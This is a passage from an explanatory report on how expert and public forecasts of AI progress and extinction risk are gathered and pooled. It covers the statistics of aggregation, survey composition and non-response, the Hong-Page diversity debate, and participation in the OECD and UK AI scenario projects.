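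The sceptics also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

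The discussion revealed some of the reasons for the gap but hardly reduced it. Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had similar results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) describes a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, which usually led to a better understanding of the problem rather than a win for one side. All of the scholars had completed their projects, so the survey excludes collaborations that broke down.

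An official needs to know what kind of disagreement she is dealing with. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies the speakers' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. She can pay for tests if experts disagree about how long AI systems can work without help, but test results won't settle a disagreement about how much people should sacrifice to avoid a small chance of disaster.

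An official may not need the experts to agree on a probability. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity will die is 1% or 25%. That is correct for a precaution worth taking at any probability above 0.5%. The official can therefore start with her own threshold and ask the experts only whether the probability is above it.

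### False precision and vague frameworks

Cremer and Whittlestone's worry that numbers convey a false sense of certainty applies especially to very small probabilities. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000 breaks even if the probability of the loss is 0.10%, the sceptics' median when the project began. The precaution is worth buying at 0.12%, their median when the project ended. No government should base a decision on that difference, since it is doubtful that anyone can tell the two probabilities apart.

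The public gave much lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for "1 in X" odds instead of percentages, and the format may affect experts' estimates too. A commenter on the XPT announcement asked whether the percentage format was partly responsible for experts' high estimates of AI risk. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller for them, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates a thousandfold.

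This matters to the city only if the experts' estimates fall on both sides of its threshold. If they range from 10% to 40%, they all support buying the lease clause, and the city doesn't need a more exact figure. If they range from 3% to 9%, the city knows that the decision is close. It also knows that a mistake would cost an average of $400,000 if it buys the clause and 3% is right, or $800,000 if it refuses and 9% is right. Calling the outcome "plausible" would not give the city any of this information. Organisers can reduce false precision by rounding the numbers, publishing the range and showing how the answers change with the wording of the question.

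Vagueness is harder to fix because nobody can show that a vague adviser was wrong. If an adviser calls ten developments plausible, she can claim to have been right whether one or nine of them happen. If she gives each a 9% chance and four happen, the city has good reason to distrust her. The chance of four or more happening was less than 1% if her forecasts were right and the events were independent.

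People can't be held accountable for forecasts about the distant future until long after they make them. An expert who gives extinction a 6% chance by 2100 will probably never see her forecast scored. Most of the questions in the 2023 collaboration resolve in 2030, so the Forecasting Research Institute will then be able to tell which side better predicted the years up to that point. It leaves open how much that side's forecasts for 2100 should then count.

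## How the mix of participants affects a pooled forecast

The city bought its lease clause because the average of one panel's 3% and another's 9% was 6%, above its threshold of 5%. If it had consulted three panels like the first and one like the second, the average would have been 4.5% and it would have refused the clause, even though no expert had changed their mind. Anyone who pools forecasts can likewise change the result by choosing whom to invite.

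### Page's identity

People often argue for mixed panels on the grounds that people with different views make different mistakes. The social scientist Scott Page is known for a formula that seems to support this. Suppose *n* forecasters each give a date *gᵢ*, their average is *ḡ*, and the event happens in year *T*. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from the group's average and the average's own error:

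*gᵢ − T = (gᵢ − ḡ) + (ḡ − T)*.

Squaring both sides gives

*(gᵢ − T)² = (gᵢ − ḡ)² + 2(gᵢ − ḡ)(ḡ − T) + (ḡ − T)²*.

Now average this over all the forecasters. The middle term disappears, because the distances above and below the average cancel out. Rearranging what is left gives Page's identity:

*(ḡ − T)² = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²*.

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts. If three people forecast 2030, 2040 and 2050 and the event happens in 2035, their squared errors are 25, 25 and 225, which average 91.7. The variance is 66.7. The difference is 25, which is the squared error of the average forecast, 2040. The same identity explains why Anna, Ben and Clara's pool got a better Brier score than the three of them did on average.

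### Why adding a dissenter doesn't always help

A new forecaster changes both terms on the right, so more disagreement does not necessarily make the average more accurate, even though the variance is subtracted. The table shows what happens when a fourth person joins the three.

| Fourth forecast | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 66.7 | 25 |
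| 2028 | 81 | 77 | 4 |
| 2080 | 575 | 350 | 225 |

Both newcomers increase the variance, but only one improves the average. The original average was too late, so any forecast earlier than 2040 would have improved it and any later one would have made it worse. The organisers can't use this rule to choose a dissenter, because they would have to know whether the average was too early or too late. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which the variance more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold.

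In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) studied fifty years of economists' forecasts of American economic output, with about 37 economists answering each time. The average tended to be further off when the economists disagreed more. That doesn't prove that disagreement does harm, since a hard question could cause both the disagreement and the error. They also found that, across almost 10,000 forecasts of several economic indicators, the average beat every individual less than 2% of the time and beat most of them less than 70% of the time.

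The identity also shows how a discussion can reduce the average individual error without improving the group's forecast. Suppose the three forecasters talk and move to 2038, 2040 and 2042. Their average squared error falls from 91.7 to 27.7, but their average forecast is still 2040, which is five years off. As *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) sets out, the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. Here the whole improvement comes from lower variance. Delphi organisers who see their experts converge therefore can't assume that the pooled forecast has become more accurate.

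### A hundred forecasters who are worth three

Page's identity holds even if the forecasters' errors are related, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes. But how much averaging reduces the error depends heavily on how closely the errors are related.

Suppose 100 forecasters' individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 years (a variance of 100). If the errors are independent, the variance of the average forecast is 100/100 = 1, so its standard error is one year. If any two forecasters' errors instead have a correlation of 0.3, we can treat each error as the sum of a shared part with a variance of 30 and a personal part with a variance of 70. The shared part might come from a war that stops chip production, or from a new method that nobody saw coming. Averaging 100 forecasts reduces the personal variance to 0.7 but leaves the shared variance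 at 30. The total variance is 30.7, so the standard error is √30.7, or about 5.5 years.

In general, for *n* forecasters with standard deviation *σ* and correlation *ρ*,

*variance of the average = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)*.

Averaging the forecasts of *n* people whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *ρ* gives the same variance as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasts. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about three. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 3.3 in this example. The table gives the standard error in years.

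| Forecasters | Independent errors | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 do better than a thousand at 0.3.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the major unsolved problems in combining forecasts, and nobody can measure the correlation for HLMI forecasts because HLMI will arrive only once. Researchers can't detect the shared error from the forecasts either. The forecasts in the example would have a standard deviation of about 8.4 years, because only the personal parts of the errors differ. A researcher who took that figure and assumed independence would report a standard error of 0.8 years instead of 5.5.

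The confidence bands in the AI Impacts surveys can't show an error that all the respondents make. The survey team produced the bands by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples from the actual respondents and recalculating the pooled curve each time. This shows how much the curve depends on which researchers happened to answer, but every sample contains the shared error.

Recruiting people who make different mistakes can help more than recruiting more people. Suppose half of the 100 participants are machine learning researchers and half are economists, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and 0.1 between them. The standard error falls from 5.5 to 4.5 years. But if the economists are less accurate, with a standard deviation of 15 years instead of 10, the standard error rises to 5.7 years, which is worse than using machine learning researchers alone.

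### Four groups in one poll

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll shows how much an enthusiastic group can affect a pooled forecast. They invited people from four sources and asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, using their less demanding definition.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
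| Greek association of AI researchers | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, people at the conferences on general intelligence were committed to the view that AI research should return to that goal. They received 20% of the invitations but sent 42% of the replies. The combined median forecast is the same as theirs, while the average of the four groups' medians is 2047. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that two of the groups attended, which helps explain why those groups replied more often.

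The groups' HLMI dates were ten years apart, but they disagreed much more about what would happen after HLMI. People from the general intelligence conferences gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within thirty years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave a median of 50%.

Müller and Bostrom also left some sceptics' answers out of the medians, because they excluded "never", which participants could tick instead of giving a year. Only seven people ticked it for the date by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, but 28 did for the 90% date. The published 90% median of 2075 would probably have been later if those 28 answers had been counted as very late dates.

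Earlier polls of conference audiences differ even more. In 2006, at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting for the workshop that gave AI its name, 100 of 123 voters said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. At a conference on general intelligence three years later, 21 respondents gave AI an even chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The questions were different, but the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

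### Region, gender and field

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the most striking difference was between regions. The pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 30 years for respondents whose first degree was from Asia, and after 74 years for those whose first degree was from North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also reports a regression that estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. A first degree from North America rather than Asia multiplied the predicted time to HLMI by about 2.9. Seniority and number of citations had no detectable effect.

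Gender made no clear difference to the forecasts either, but this is very weak evidence that men and women forecast alike. Only about 5% of respondents were women, and the estimate is so imprecise that their typical forecast of the time to HLMI could have been anywhere from about a third to 1.7 times as long as the men's.

The size of the regional gap depended on the question. People educated in Asia and those educated in North America both expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers in ten to eleven years, but their median forecasts for full automation of labour were 104 and 169 years, respectively. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that people educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Because the two surveys compared different groups, we can't tell exactly how much the gap has shrunk. In either year, inviting more people educated in North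 America would probably have made the pooled forecast later, even if AI research had looked the same to all participants.

Differences between fields seem much smaller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares its median of 2057 for machine learning researchers with medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists in a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh.

LEAP includes people from further outside machine learning. Its first full report compares computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers on 68 forecasts about AI progress. The six pairs of groups give 408 comparisons, of which 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* treats 32 as close to chance, which is reasonable, since the same people answered many related questions and a chance difference on one could easily appear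 on others. But each group had at most 119 members, so the panel could have missed modest differences.

The gap between the general public and the experts is larger than the gaps between experts in different fields. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 update, the public's median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, seven years after the experts'. The public also expected AI to assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the experts expected 18%. Because experts are few and members of the public are easy to recruit, a pool that weights everyone equally would mostly reflect the public's views.

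### Disagreement and uncertainty in LEAP

LEAP also measured how much of the spread in its forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. On many questions, each expert estimated the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the outcome. The researchers fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and averaged these distributions. The variance of the averaged distribution is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means.

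Suppose Dan's distribution for the arrival of AGI has a mean of 2040, Eva's has a mean of 2060, and each has a standard deviation of 10 years. In an equally weighted pool, their individual uncertainty contributes a variance of 100. Their disagreement contributes another 100, because each mean is 10 years from the average of 2050. If they talked until their means matched, half of the pooled variance would remain.

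LEAP's experts are similar to Dan and Eva. Across all the questions where the split could be calculated, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%. These figures depend partly on the shape of the fitted distributions, especially in the tails, where the experts gave no answers.

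The even split means that choosing different experts could change a pooled forecast a great deal, but setting a quota for each field might not, because most of the disagreement is between experts in the same field. The 51% also excludes any error that the whole panel shares.

### People who don't answer

In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. If the respondents give HLMI an average probability of 50% by some year, the average for everyone invited could in theory be anywhere between 7.5% and 92.5%, depending on what the other 85% believe. Those extremes are implausible, but the survey represents everyone invited only if the nonrespondents' views are fairly similar to the respondents'.

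AI Impacts checked for non-response bias in its 2016 survey by looking up public information on 399 researchers who hadn't replied. They had more citations than the respondents (4,528 on average compared with 2,741) and had worked in the field for longer (11.1 years compared with 8.6), but neither characteristic predicted respondents' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Region did, but similar shares of the two groups had studied in Asia (34% of non-respondents and 31% of respondents). This is good evidence against a large bias from any of these characteristics, but it can't rule out a bias from characteristics that AI Impacts didn't measure.

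Grace and colleagues also checked their 2023 survey for response bias and found none large enough to affect the results much. They had tested in advance whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one small group of researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money replied much more often, so Grace and colleagues offered the payment to everyone.

LEAP's expert respondents differed from the people it invited in two ways that could matter more. In the first wave, 28% of respondents had ties to *effective altruism*, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it includes many people who worry about AI. The definition of ties was broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents.

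### Knowledge and interests

Employees of AI laboratories may have seen systems that the public won't see for months. They may also be biased towards short timelines, because they own shares that are worth more if investors expect AGI soon or because they want to believe that their work is about to matter. Excluding them from the pool removes both this bias and their knowledge of unreleased systems.

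Heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates than most experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites their predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of its panel rejects. But the panel's industry group didn't forecast systematically faster progress than its economists or policy researchers, so working in industry alone doesn't seem to lead people to very early dates. This is weak evidence about the leading laboratories, since only 20 of the industry group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and colleagues with earlier dates may have declined to take part.

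Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can still be accurate. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public, who had much less at stake, underestimated progress the most.

People can also join a survey, or a field, because they are worried. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave human extinction from AI a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. As Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result, more thought should improve a forecast, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to think about it. (That result comes from a table in their preprint in which 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome over 10%. The next table gives a median of only 5%, so they can't both be right if they describe the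 same group.)

LEAP tries to keep its panellists' interests from biasing their answers by giving prizes for accuracy. This may work for questions that resolve next year, but a prize for correctly predicting when AGI arrives is a much weaker incentive, because some winners may have to wait decades to receive it.

### Correcting the mix

Organisers can set a *quota* for each group before they send invitations. A quota would have stopped the general intelligence conferences from supplying 42% of Müller and Bostrom's replies. To choose useful quotas, organisers need to know which characteristics go with different forecasts. In 2016, a quota for region would have mattered far more than one for seniority. The people who fill a quota also need to resemble the rest of their group.

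*Reweighting* corrects the mix after participants have answered. LEAP uses *raking*, a standard method in opinion polling. The researchers adjust everyone's weight until the share of laboratory employees, for example, matches their share among the people originally invited. They then do the same for age, gender, continent and other characteristics. Each adjustment slightly changes the shares matched earlier, so they repeat the cycle until all the shares roughly match. In the first wave, this raised the weight of laboratory employees from 8% to 16% and lowered that of people with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%.

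The forecasts hardly moved. In each of the first three waves, the typical change in an expert median was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. Such small changes are not very surprising. If people with ties to effective altruism expected AGI in 2040 on average and everyone else in 2050, cutting the first group's share from 28% to 14% would move the overall average by only 1.4 years, from 2047.2 to 2048.6.

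Reweighting also assumes that the laboratory employees who answered can represent those who didn't. An engineer who has just seen a remarkable unreleased system may have the most useful information and the strongest reason to keep quiet, and doubling her colleagues' weights wouldn't add that information to the pooled forecast.

Other organisers give more weight to people with a good record, as Cooke's method does. In the research that McAndrew and colleagues reviewed, weighting by past performance and similar refinements improved only marginally on equal weights. For AI timelines, the method also depends on skill at short-term questions carrying over to forecasts decades ahead.

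LEAP provides a small test of how much such weights would change a pooled forecast. The researchers split 832 members of the public into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on their earlier answers to 24 short-term questions on subjects such as the weather and share prices. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on half of the AI forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress than the other on 28% of the forecasts and more on 22%. Giving the more accurate group extra weight would therefore have moved some forecasts up and others down, with no clear overall direction.

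The most drastic remedy is to keep only a *small selected crowd* of the best forecasters. If errors have a correlation of 0.3, the other 95 people in a panel of 100 add little. The average of five forecasters with a standard deviation of 8 years instead of 10 would have a standard error of 5.3 years, slightly better than the full panel's 5.5. However, people with the best records may also think alike. If selecting them raises the correlation to 0.5, the standard error is 6.2 years and the full panel is better. The organisers can compare the five forecasters' records on resolved questions, but they can't measure the correlation between the errors in their AGI dates until AGI arrives.

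## How the mix of participants affects a shared framework

Suppose Clara is ill on the day the researcher questions the three experts. Without her, the pooled chance that AI will do most remote office work by 2035 rises from 36% to 50%. Anyone else who says 8% would bring the pool back to 36%, even if their only reason is that they think investors will soon lose interest in AI. The map is harder to repair, because that takes someone who shares Clara's idea that long jobs and new procedures both depend on a system noticing its own mistakes. If nobody else has that idea, the map lacks the milestone and both of its arrows, and a regulator who relies on the map won't test whether systems notice their own mistakes.

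Adding more people with the same background does little to fill such gaps. Suppose a machine learning researcher has a 1% chance of mentioning a certain milestone in an interview, and a developmental psychologist has a 30% chance. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least one of thirty machine learning researchers mentions it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, which is lower than the chance for a single psychologist. With five psychologists, the chance rises to 83%. By contrast, one answer among 31 in a pooled forecast can move the average by at most about 3 percentage points.

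### People who study minds

Cremer and Whittlestone would invite cognitive scientists, philosophers, developmental psychologists, evolutionary biologists or researchers on animal cognition, as well as machine learning researchers, to help map the path towards HLMI. The specialists on minds know the order in which abilities develop in people and animals. If infants learn that a hidden toy still exists before they learn to plan a search for it, a developmental psychologist could propose an arrow from object permanence to planning that an engineer might never think of.

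AI doesn't have to develop abilities in the same order as children, though. Children pick up cups years before they solve equations, but AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad while robots were still worse than people at ordinary physical tasks. A psychologist who drew an arrow from handling objects to mathematics would have been wrong about AI. The panel therefore needs both a psychologist to propose arrows and someone who knows the AI systems to check them.

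Cremer and Whittlestone also expect varied groups to do better in general. When they argue for including non-experts, they cite Lu Hong and Scott Page for the idea that more varied views make errors cancel out. Errors can cancel in an average, as Page's identity shows, but the cited work is about a different process, in which people take turns improving a single solution.

### Two weak problem-solvers who beat the best one

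Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) reports that randomly chosen teams did better than teams of the best individual performers. A small example from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* shows how this can happen. The example has four possible solutions, and the table shows where each of three problem-solvers ends up from each starting point.

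| Starting solution (value) | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |

Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, and Solvers 2 and 3 each average 0.69. Two copies of Solver 1 still average 0.75, because they both get stuck at b. But if Solvers 2 and 3 take turns, Solver 3 gets from a to b and Solver 2 continues to c. The two weaker solvers together average 0.81, which is better than two copies of the best one.

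Hong and Page ran a much larger version on a computer, and *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated it. Each of 2,000 points on a loop has a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points stand for better solutions. Each problem-solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible problem-solvers. A problem-solver tries its steps in order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. In a group, the next member continues from where the previous one stopped.

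Across 1,000 random landscapes, groups of nine randomly chosen problem-solvers reached an average height of 94.82, while groups of the nine best individuals reached 92.53. The random group did better 97.6% of the time. The best individuals were often very similar. On one landscape, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, so they had few ways to help one another when they got stuck.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

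Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain their result. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial. It assumes that no single problem-solver always finds the best solution, but that all of them together always do. It also requires an unlimited supply of identical copies of each problem-solver.

Thompson illustrates this with a die whose six faces stand for six problem-solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, so a random group of fifty will find the best solution. In 10,000 throws, the best problem-solver will almost certainly come up at least fifty times, so the "fifty best" are fifty copies of the same one, and they all get stuck where one does. The random group's win is therefore unsurprising, and the comparison is unrealistic because an employer can't hire fifty copies of the same applicant.

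Thompson also repeated Hong and Page's computer experiment with groups of ten. The groups with the greatest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concludes that the experiment shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

Grim and colleagues don't think this criticism defeats the result. The theorem lacked a condition about tied solutions, but that is easy to add. They cite Kuehn's 2017 reply, which found that Thompson's other objections do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result. They also say that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, contrary to one of her main claims. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* responds to the defenders with a version of the theorem without copies, in which ability beats diversity.

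Grim and colleagues' own objection is more useful for choosing a panel. On a random landscape, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" performers are merely lucky. Real experts do well on many problems of the same kind. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, skill on one problem carried over to others, and groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. The outcome also depended on how the groups worked together and how many methods were available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

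### Does drawing a map meet the conditions?

Organisers of a milestone map can't choose the best mapmakers, because nobody has a track record of making accurate maps. But the theorem's conditions help show at which stage a varied panel is most likely to improve a map.

| Condition | Listing milestones | Choosing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees which of two versions is better | Roughly, if a longer list counts as better | No, because experts dispute the arrows |
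| Nobody makes the result worse | Roughly, because the group can remove a useless milestone later | No, because a persuasive expert can add a false arrow or remove a true one |
| Someone can improve any imperfect version | Only if the panel covers every relevant field | Only if someone knows the missing connection |

The case for a varied group is strongest when the experts are listing milestones, because drawing arrows between milestones often requires detailed technical judgement. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier studies found that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. Whether variable binding makes mathematical reasoning possible looks more like a technical problem. Organisers could let experts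 from every field propose milestones and arrows, then give more weight to specialists when the group decides which arrows to keep.

Hong and Page use "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience, according to the University of Michigan news item *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*. A panel drawn from every continent could still lack this kind of diversity if all its members think about memory as engineers do.

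### Variety makes agreement harder

Cremer and Whittlestone expect that a large, varied group would eventually draw a more robust map, but would find it much harder than a small group of similar people, which makes the small group tempting. They cite a 2008 paper on foresight by Mikko Rask, whose title describes the trade-off as one between "increasing variety and productive convergence". A panel needs variety to find what a narrower group would miss, but it also has to converge on something others can use.

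Ten milestones allow 90 possible arrows, and twenty allow 380, so at a minute per arrow, the discussion grows from an hour and a half to more than six hours. A psychologist and an engineer may also need much of the first hour to agree on what "memory" means.

Groups can reach agreement faster by copying one another, but they then lose the benefit of their different views. Suppose five experts judge an arrow in the framework, and each has a 70% chance of being right alone. If they vote independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the first expert speaks and the others defer to her, the vote is unanimous but right only 70% of the time. Outsiders would probably trust the unanimous vote more, although it is less reliable. Private votes before the discussion would at least record each expert's own view.

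Most real groups fall between these extremes. The human ransomware panel that Lorenz and Fritz examined moved towards the average without saying so. *The more the merrier?* lists groupthink, free-riding and polarisation (in which discussion pushes a group towards a more extreme view) among the effects that can seriously harm a group's work. Its own results suggest that large groups may not be better for complex problems whose answers are hard to prove right, even when the members work separately. Mapping the milestones towards HLMI is a problem of this kind.

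A vote can also remove the knowledge that the organisers invited a specialist to provide. Suppose a panel consists of one researcher on animal cognition and four machine learning researchers. She is right about an arrow on the map, but has only a 30% chance of convincing each colleague. She needs two of them for a majority, which happens only 35% of the time. If the organisers mark doubtful arrows, as Cremer and Whittlestone suggest, hers could stay as a minority view.

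Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, used computer simulations to study where to place different kinds of people in a network. When people differed in ability, mixing them locally worked best at every stage. When they differed in knowledge, keeping similar people together worked best in the long run because it preserved more variety across the network. Psychologists and engineers might therefore do better to draft separate maps before merging them. Cremer and Whittlestone would instead have one mixed group draw the whole map for their question about voter manipulation. The evidence for separate drafts comes only from simulations, and the drafts could be harder to merge, but researchers could compare the two designs with real experts.

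### Who contributed to the OECD and UK scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people about AI in 2030, choosing them for deep knowledge of computer science or robotics. Five worked in Europe, two in North America, one in South America and one in Asia. None held a post in psychology, although the scenarios rate social interaction, creativity and metacognition. Psychologists did help design the rating scales, so they influenced what a 3 or a 4 means.

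The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures later reviewed the scenarios, and Hobbs and colleagues refined them in response. Reviewers can object to an implausible rating, but starting from a draft with four speeds of progress probably makes them less likely to propose a different structure, such as one based on who controls AI.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) drew on a wider range of people for its 2023 scenarios. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) names 29 outside experts, including an economist, a law professor, an ethicist, doctors and many computer scientists. Officials responsible for health, education, crime and intelligence also contributed. The process produced 27 smaller uncertainties, including public sentiment, unequal access to AI and dependence on global supply chains, none of which the OECD's nine scales measure. The two projects also addressed different questions,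 so the choice of participants can't fully explain the difference.

GO-Science then grouped the 27 into its five critical uncertainties, which shows how convergence can leave out possible futures. It combined use of AI with public sentiment on a single scale, with widespread use and positive feelings at one end and less use and negative feelings at the other. A future in which AI is widely used but disliked fits neither end. GO-Science knew that its two-way choices were unrealistically simple and restored detail when it wrote the narratives, one of which includes a strong public backlash against automation.

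Six of the 29 outside experts worked for Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. They may have known more than most about what was coming, but their employer has an interest in one of the five uncertainties, whether large companies would keep control of advanced AI. The organisers could recalculate a pooled forecast without those six answers, but they could not remove the six experts' influence from a finished narrative.

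The two projects also share some people. Nick Jennings was one of the OECD's nine interviewees and one of the UK's outside experts, and Dexter Docherty helped write the OECD scenarios and also advised GO-Science. If both sets of scenarios include a future in which progress slows, the two groups did not think of it quite independently.

### Thirty-two members of the public

GO-Science also commissioned a research company, Thinks, to find out what the public thought of the five scenarios. Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, and each attended two workshops. In the first, they discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI, then considered the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each scenario. In the second, they ranked the main risks and opportunities and discussed who should act on them.

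The participants put safety first. They considered mass job losses and a public backlash inevitable, although a few expected only "teething problems". They preferred *AI Disappoints*, the scenario with the slowest progress, but disagreed about whether it was realistic. One person described it as a future in which "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

The workshops added two key findings to GO-Science's list. Participants thought safety was paramount, and they held government and regulators responsible for safe AI and for protecting jobs. But the workshops weren't part of the four stages in which GO-Science built the scenarios. Participants reacted to five futures that experts had already chosen.

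The choice of scenarios probably affected those reactions. All five are troubling, because GO-Science left out new government policies and avoided mostly favourable futures. It acknowledges that this probably made risks easier to imagine than opportunities, though participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios.

Thirty-two people are too few to measure public opinion. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. But such a group can be large enough to find problems that experts have missed. If one person in ten would raise a given problem, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 32 randomly chosen people would. GO-Science says it had to work faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked, and that the experts it spoke to wanted a much larger public discussion.

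### Accuracy and legitimacy

A clerk might make the city's map more accurate because she may know that half her job is phoning colleagues about missing forms, which an AI researcher might not think of. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that non-experts often have this kind of knowledge as users, and quickly learn enough of the technical side to contribute. GO-Science's participants, for example, worried that people would lose skills they would need if AI failed. This is a claim about cause and effect that could be wrong, and it could be added to a map as an arrow.

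The clerk also has a claim to be heard because the city's plans will affect her, whether or not she knows anything about AI that the experts don't. If the city can prepare for only one of two futures, it has to decide whose losses matter more, and a machine learning researcher has no special authority on that question.

These two reasons call for different panels. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they conflate different concepts of diversity. To find a missing milestone, the city may need a specialist in animal cognition, even if such specialists are rare in the population. To decide whose jobs to protect first, it needs a group that resembles the people affected, not one scientist from each discipline.

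GO-Science first narrowed 32 combinations of outcomes to the 13 that made sense, a step that required knowledge of AI and politics. The experts then voted on which of the 13 were diverse and interesting enough to develop, which partly meant choosing which futures deserved the government's attention. Members of the public could have joined that vote after a short briefing.

### The case for participatory technology assessment

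*Participatory technology assessment* involves citizens in judging a technology. Its methods include citizens' juries, scenario exercises, and deliberative polls, which ask people for their opinions after they have studied and discussed an issue. Cremer and Whittlestone want to use such methods for AI because a few governments, defence agencies, and large companies now make most of the important decisions, while the people affected have little control.

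Cremer and Whittlestone think canaries could make these assessments more useful, since citizens can't study every new AI system. If AI became good at learning a firm's procedures, for example, the city could bring together clerks, managers and other residents to discuss retraining while most of the jobs still existed. They point to Taiwan, where many people took part in an open consultation on difficult questions of technology policy. They present the benefits for AI as a hypothesis. Evidence from other technologies is hard to compare, because researchers have judged different methods by different goals.

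An organisation can also use public consultation to legitimise a decision it has already made. For example, a city might sign a contract to automate its records office, then ask residents which department should come next. Residents would appear to have consented without having had a chance to refuse. Cremer and Whittlestone distinguish this from real participation, and accept that nobody has fully worked out how to make citizens' conclusions count in a representative democracy.

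A good test of participants' influence is what they can still change. By this standard, participants in GO-Science's workshops had little influence on the scenarios. But GO-Science wasn't asking anyone to approve a policy, since the scenarios contain no new UK policies. A city that wanted more than reactions from a jury could promise in advance to answer each of its recommendations in writing, or let the jury choose which scenarios the city's planners must study.

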